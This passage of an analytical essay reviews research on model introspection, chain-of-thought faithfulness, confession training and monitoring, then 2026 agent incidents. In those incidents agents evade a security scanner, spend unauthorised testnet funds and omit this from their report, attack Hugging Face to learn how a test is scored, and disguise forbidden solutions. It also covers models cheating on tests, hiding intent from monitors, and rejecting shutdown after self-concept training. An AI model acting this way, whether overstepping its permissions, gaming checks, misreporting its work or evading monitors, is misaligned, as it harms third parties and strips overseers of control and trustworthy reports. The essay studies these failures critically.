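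The model failed most trials. In one, with "ocean" injected, it denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. When the model succeeded, it often also made claims about what the injection felt like, which Lindsey regards as possible confabulation.

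Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Burge's questions about ownership. Lindsey asked a model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different concept had less effect, and injecting bread after the forced reply did not make the model accept the word. The model's answer seems to have depended on some trace of what it had been about to say.

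This resembles choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, except that Lindsey had to plant the supporting evidence first. It is also one of the few results in which the trace affects what a model does next, because the trace determines whether the model disowns the word. However, the model's judgment is about whether the word was intended, not whether it was a good answer.

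### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

Later experiments suggest that noticing an injection and identifying the injected concept are separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two openly available models, from the Qwen and Llama families, often detected injections and made no false claims in trials without one (30 trials for one model and 50 for the other). But they frequently named the wrong concept, often guessing apples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that the model detected 242 of them at least 32 per cent of the time and the rest less often. A simple formula applied to the injected patterns accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in detection, so detection depends considerably on which pattern the researchers inject.

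A model that reports an injection might have detected that something is wrong without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues tested this possibility by adding trials in which they altered the prompt but not the activations, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, often described these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and still tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened.

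Singh and colleagues' results show that success in the original task could come from a general sensitivity to oddity. In their example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity inside it passed a threshold. This would satisfy the requirement that the report depend on the state, but the program would no more be examining itself than the calculator's correcting circuit is. The results don't show that the models tested can't introspect, since a person can notice a thought and still be wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues also could not run Lindsey's version of the test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

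They therefore want evidence of what they call second-order computation, in which the system represents something about its own representations, such as that an answer was a guess. Lindsey also counts such a representation among the criteria for introspective awareness, but acknowledges having only indirect evidence for one. This condition is the more important one for the reflection requirement, because a warning signal can make a system stop, but the system must somehow register a guess as a guess to find fault with it.

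Some more recent work looks for the mechanism inside models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report simple internal signals whose causes the researchers could check. The parts of the network used to report planted signals overlapped moderately with those used to report signals that arose normally. This makes it less likely that concept injection reveals only an artifact of the experimental setup. The paper leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access.

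### Monitoring beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied states that affect a model's answers, whereas the concepts in the earlier experiments had nothing to do with the task. They asked the model questions with a false claim attached, for instance that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. While the model reasoned, they repeatedly copied its activations into a separate run of the same model and had that run put them into words. They took the model's belief that the capital is Paris to be stronger the more often "Paris" appeared in these descriptions.

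Attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia strengthened the corresponding belief more than attributing it to an anonymous internet post. Amplifying one of the two beliefs also shifted the model's preference between the answers in the expected direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A shift in preference may not change the answer, but these states evidently have some influence on what the models say.

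To test monitoring, the researchers sorted belief strengths into low, middle and high. They showed a model 30 labelled examples, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. Accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. When the researchers planted the false belief in Gemma 3 27B and left the text unchanged, the share of factual questions on which the model rated the strength of that belief as high rose from 17 to 47 per cent.

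Singh and colleagues also had a simple classifier label the factual questions, giving it only two names from each, such as "France" and "Rome". It scored 50 to 57 per cent, compared with 42 to 54 for the models. The models may therefore have learned which names tend to go with strong beliefs, perhaps because some names are more common, without monitoring anything. In a similar earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models had learned to predict labels that were based on their own activations. When Singh and colleagues removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

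The planted belief is harder to explain away, because the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model works out its label from the names, disturbing its representation of the names will disturb the label too. This reply seems fair. If a clerk's glasses distort a number, both his total and his estimate of how hard the sum is may change, even though he has not monitored his own adding.

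Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues started from a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires a system to revise its beliefs in response to monitoring. They showed that beliefs affect answers and that reports about beliefs can change when the beliefs do. Self-criticism also requires monitoring to update beliefs, and they leave open how it would do so. For example, a model might report only a weak belief that the answer is New York and still answer "New York".

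### When a self-description changes what a model chooses

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found the opposite combination, in which self-descriptions affect models' choices but do not report any state the models were already in. They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues in which the model explained what "I" refers to. In one version, "I" referred to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and in another it referred to the running process. They excluded any dialogue that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

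The trained models then responded to written scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one thing, such as the parameters or the running process, while keeping everything else the same. Each model had to approve or reject the proposal.

| What the model learned to call "I" | What the maintainer proposed | Change in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | Replace them and delete every copy | +45 |
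| The running process | End it and start another | +52 |
| Its family of models | Retire the series | +27 |
| Its goal | Replace it with another | +8 |
| Its preferences | Replace them with others | +24 |

The training did not make the models generally more protective. Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 other combinations of self-description and proposal. A model that identified with its parameters approved its own shutdown in 74 per cent of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated system.

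A model's representation of itself can strongly affect its choices, even when researchers chose that representation more or less arbitrarily. The models made these choices by answering written questions, and they might behave differently if they could actually protect their parameters. The training also gave the models something to identify with but no standard for judging themselves. As in Korsgaard's account of practical identity, how the models represented themselves affected what they would accept, but none of them assessed whether the identity was a good one.

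### What chains of thought leave out

A model's chain of thought can misrepresent what drove its answer. This is true even though, unlike most reports about a choice, it comes before the answer and can help to produce it. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

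Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded an illegitimate shortcut. It learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in under 2 per cent of cases.

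These studies test what models mention without being asked, which Plunkett and colleagues distinguish from what models can report. Petitmengin's interviews showed a similar difference in people, who detected far more switched photographs after someone had helped them recall their choice. A hint can also affect a model's answer in one step, without written reasoning, but for a hard calculation the model may need to write down intermediate results, which a reader can then follow.

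Developers rely on the accuracy of a model's chain of thought when they use another model to check it for signs of misconduct. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

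In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called monitoring a model's chain of thought a fragile opportunity, because further training or new designs could remove it. They asked developers to keep measuring how well their models can be monitored this way. Later that year, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors did much better when they could read chains of thought than when they saw only actions and answers, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

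Baker and colleagues' result also bears on self-criticism. Penalising the model for writing that it intended to cheat changed what it wrote about its behaviour more than it changed the behaviour itself. A developer who saw only the improved chains of thought might think that the model had learned to reject cheating.

### Training models to admit breaches

Researchers can instead leave the chain of thought alone and ask the model for a separate admission afterwards. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a report that lists the instructions it had to satisfy and states whether it satisfied them. A judge rewarded the report only for honesty, and the report did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated to get a good score lost no reward by admitting it.

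In tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI reported an average false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent. A false negative is a case in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. The rate is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed is higher. For example, if a model broke its instructions in 20 per cent of all cases, and did so without confessing in 4.4 per cent of all cases, it would leave 22 per cent of its breaches unconfessed. The rate of false confessions also matters, because a model that confessed every time would have no false negatives.

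Chloe Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model trained to admit simple factual mistakes when asked would also admit to more serious things. They gave the trained model tasks with a hidden objective and instructed it to conceal that objective. Questioning the model identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Without the training, the model lied when questioned, and the score was 0.

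Most such admissions don't require introspection. A model can reread its answer, compare it with the instruction and see that it wrote 600 words when the limit was 500. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to be lenient about work they have just done, so it is useful that a separate reward for honesty can lead them to admit its faults. A model would need introspection to admit breaches that can't be seen in the text, such as presenting a guess as something it had worked out, and those are also the hardest for a judge to check.

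The confession comes after the answer and, by design, does not affect it. A developer can use it to reject the answer or find a weakness in the training, but the model may do the same thing on the next task and confess again. To become self-criticism, the confession would have to change how the model works, for instance by being added to notes that the model reads before similar tasks. Developers could also reward the model for having less to confess. That would connect the confession to the model's conduct, but it would also create an incentive to hide breaches, and the separate reward was meant to remove that incentive.

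## What deployed AI agents do with rules they can state

An AI agent works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing its next step, sometimes for days. A confession comes after the answer, but an agent that notices a rule violation mid-task can still stop. Agents write out reasoning as they work, so investigators can compare what an agent wrote about a rule with what it did next. Several incidents in 2026 allow this comparison, although most of the agents were working in tests or inside the company that built them, not for customers.

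Five questions apply to each incident: (1) did the agent have the rule, (2) did it mention the rule in its reasoning, (3) did it judge its own act to be a breach, (4) did that judgement change the act, and (5) did it report the breach afterwards? The fourth question matters most for self-criticism.

### Three breaches at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which some of the company's staff were trying out. In one test, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit results to GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access and published its work on GitHub.

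The restrictions should have settled which instruction took priority, since nobody who wanted the results on a public site would have blocked access to it. Without such restrictions, a clerk given one instruction by his supervisor and another on a form might follow the form in good faith. OpenAI does not say whether the model's reasoning mentioned the conflict.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner. It openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. These comments gave the user a chance to object, but the model did not treat the block as a reason to stop.

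In June, an OpenAI research model updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype needed funds on a test network, where the tokens have no real value. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any it might find, but it found one it could open and spent the tokens. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes some of its reasoning. The model asked whether using the funds was ethical, called them "effectively abandoned", noted that they were worthless and went ahead. Its final report left out whose funds it had used, and OpenAI discovered the incident three months later.

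### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and break into a target program using one specified weakness. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method, but the permitted method could not work on an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were trying to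 find out how OpenAI scored the test.

These agents could state the rule and discussed it at length. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described their actions as unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

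The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the permitted weakness, so many of them worked on ways to make a forbidden solution look like a permitted one. They understood the rule in detail, but here they treated it as a condition for getting marks. Like Hurley's lever-pressing rats, they were responding to what brought a reward, and they could do that even if the rule had no authority for them.

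About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task disallowed. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure reliable. METR noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

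The table gives the answers to the five questions for the four incidents in which the agents' conduct is known in most detail.

| Incident | Had the rule? | Mentioned it? | Judged the act a breach? | Did this change the act? | Reported it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Yes, alongside a conflicting one | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Evading the scanner | It met a block | Yes | It knew it was evading a check | No | Yes, to the user |
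| Spending test funds | It lacked permission | Yes | No, it decided the act was acceptable | No | No |
| Attacking Hugging Face | Yes | Often | Often | Rarely | Not to any human |

### Agents that stopped, asked or apologised

A few agents in the Hugging Face incident did hold back. One recognised that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to stay out of it. A second agent had obtained access that let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use that access because of the ethical risk, but it kept using other stolen access.

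A third agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this was appropriate and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the email as unwanted contact and an attempt to manipulate a person, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. This is the closest thing to self-criticism in these transcripts, because the agent questioned its own plan and the answer changed what it did. But both agents were taking part in a break-in at the time. A norm about approaching strangers seems to have affected how they dealt with people but not computers, much as Hurley's imaginary monkey could reason about rank but not about fruit.

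The agents also developed rules for shared work, including holds, vetoes and ownership of files. When the owner of one shared file went silent and the file disappeared, another agent considered whether replacing it without permission would be worse than leaving it missing. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. This resembles what Blanshard called suspending a rule for a greater good. A less scrupulous agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead. Agents that had caused false alarms apologised to the group without prompting, and one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name.

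So agents of this kind can keep to a rule, make a reasoned exception and own up to a mistake. That makes it harder to attribute their silence towards humans to a lack of ability. They did these things for one another, under rules that mostly served the cheating. One researcher suggested to the investigators that training might explain this, since OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances.

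An agent may stop without judging that it ought to. A few minutes before submitting its work, one agent removed a device it had set up to spy on the scorer, but its reasoning concerned only the risk of failing its own task. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier. In the publishing test, however, they gave up because they had not found a way through.

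A later case is similarly unclear. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent, after a reset of the text it was working from, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions planted by attackers, but is uncertain. Nothing in this account indicates that the agent rejected its own plan.

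### Forgetting, outweighing and reinterpreting

An agent that breaks a rule it once had may no longer represent the rule when it acts. It may also represent the rule but give more weight to something else, or interpret the rule as permitting the act.

Agents probably break some rules because they forget them. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training one to remember them better made it comply for longer. But forgetting can't explain why some agents mentioned the limits of their task while exceeding them. Researchers could test for forgetting by repeating the rule shortly before the point where an agent usually breaks it.

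The agent that carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same seems to have let other considerations outweigh the rule. This fits Sarma's prediction that a system trained by reward will cross any boundary for a large enough gain. Other behaviour in the same incident fits less well. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents. Many of them thought they had already lost their chance of a passing score, so they had little to lose. But an agent that compared only its own expected rewards would still have had no reason to run the experiments, unless its training had rewarded the group's success.

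The research model that spent the test funds reinterpreted the rule. Its question was fair, since most people would allow some exceptions for abandoned property. But OpenAI objected that the model had substituted its own estimate of the likely harm for the account holder's permission. The omission from the final report also counts against the model, because someone who honestly thinks an exception applies has no need to hide it. However, a summary of a long task may leave things out innocently. If the tokens' worthlessness was the model's real reason, it should refuse to spend valuable ones in the same position. It should also accept the same excuse from another agent as readily as from itself. This is worth checking because models tend to judge their own work leniently.

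People break rules in all three ways. The correcting clerk forgets to initial a correction at the end of a long day. He leaves early to catch his train, knowing that he shouldn't. He takes pencils home on the theory that the office has stopped using them. Nobody concludes from this that the office's rules don't guide him, because they still affect much of what he does. He initials most of his corrections, and he stops breaking a rule when a colleague reminds him of it.

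An agent's breach of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule doesn't affect its behavior. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how often agents do something when a rule forbids it with how often they do it when no rule applies. If the rates were the same, the rule would have no effect, even if the agents discussed it fluently. The incident reports don't provide this comparison.

### How far the incidents can be generalised

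The known cases are a small and unrepresentative selection. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's list of 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful and unintended actions. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

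Even within the Hugging Face incident, the base rates are unclear. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack joined in, but many had found the board only because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators came from a search for agents that had used the board. Thousands of other agents probably had impossible tasks too, and any that gave up honestly would be missing from the sample.

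The agents' reasoning may also misrepresent what drove them, as experiments on chains of thought have shown. Much of the evidence reached the public through the company responsible. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the July investigation, and its lawyers had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. In another incident, agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

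*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI taking unauthorised actions in tests. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes a disclosure by Anthropic that included an agent submitting a federal form against instructions. Without the agents' reasoning, nobody can tell whether they forgot the instruction, decided something else mattered more, or reinterpreted it.

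### Why an agent's own monitoring is not enough

The Hugging Face agents often noticed that they were exceeding their task, so a better ability to detect breaches would not by itself have prevented the attack. They mostly carried on anyway, and never reported the breaches to anyone who could have stopped them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened.

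An outside monitor can act on a judgement that the agent ignores. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of steps can break a rule even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and OpenAI graded it itself.

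Another copy of the same model may not be a reliable monitor. One agent did veto another's email, but most agents that found the message board joined the attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents declined tasks on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place, so individual refusals did little to restrain the group. The investigators had a related problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

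The case for outside checks on AI agents depends on how often their own judgement fails to stop them and how much harm they can do before someone else notices. The case is the same whether or not norms guide the agents, just as an office audits its accounts even when its clerks are honest and competent.

Outside checks also matter when a model appears to have improved. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could mean models had learned to evade detection, and that distinguishing this from real improvement would require deep access to a developer's internal systems. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause.
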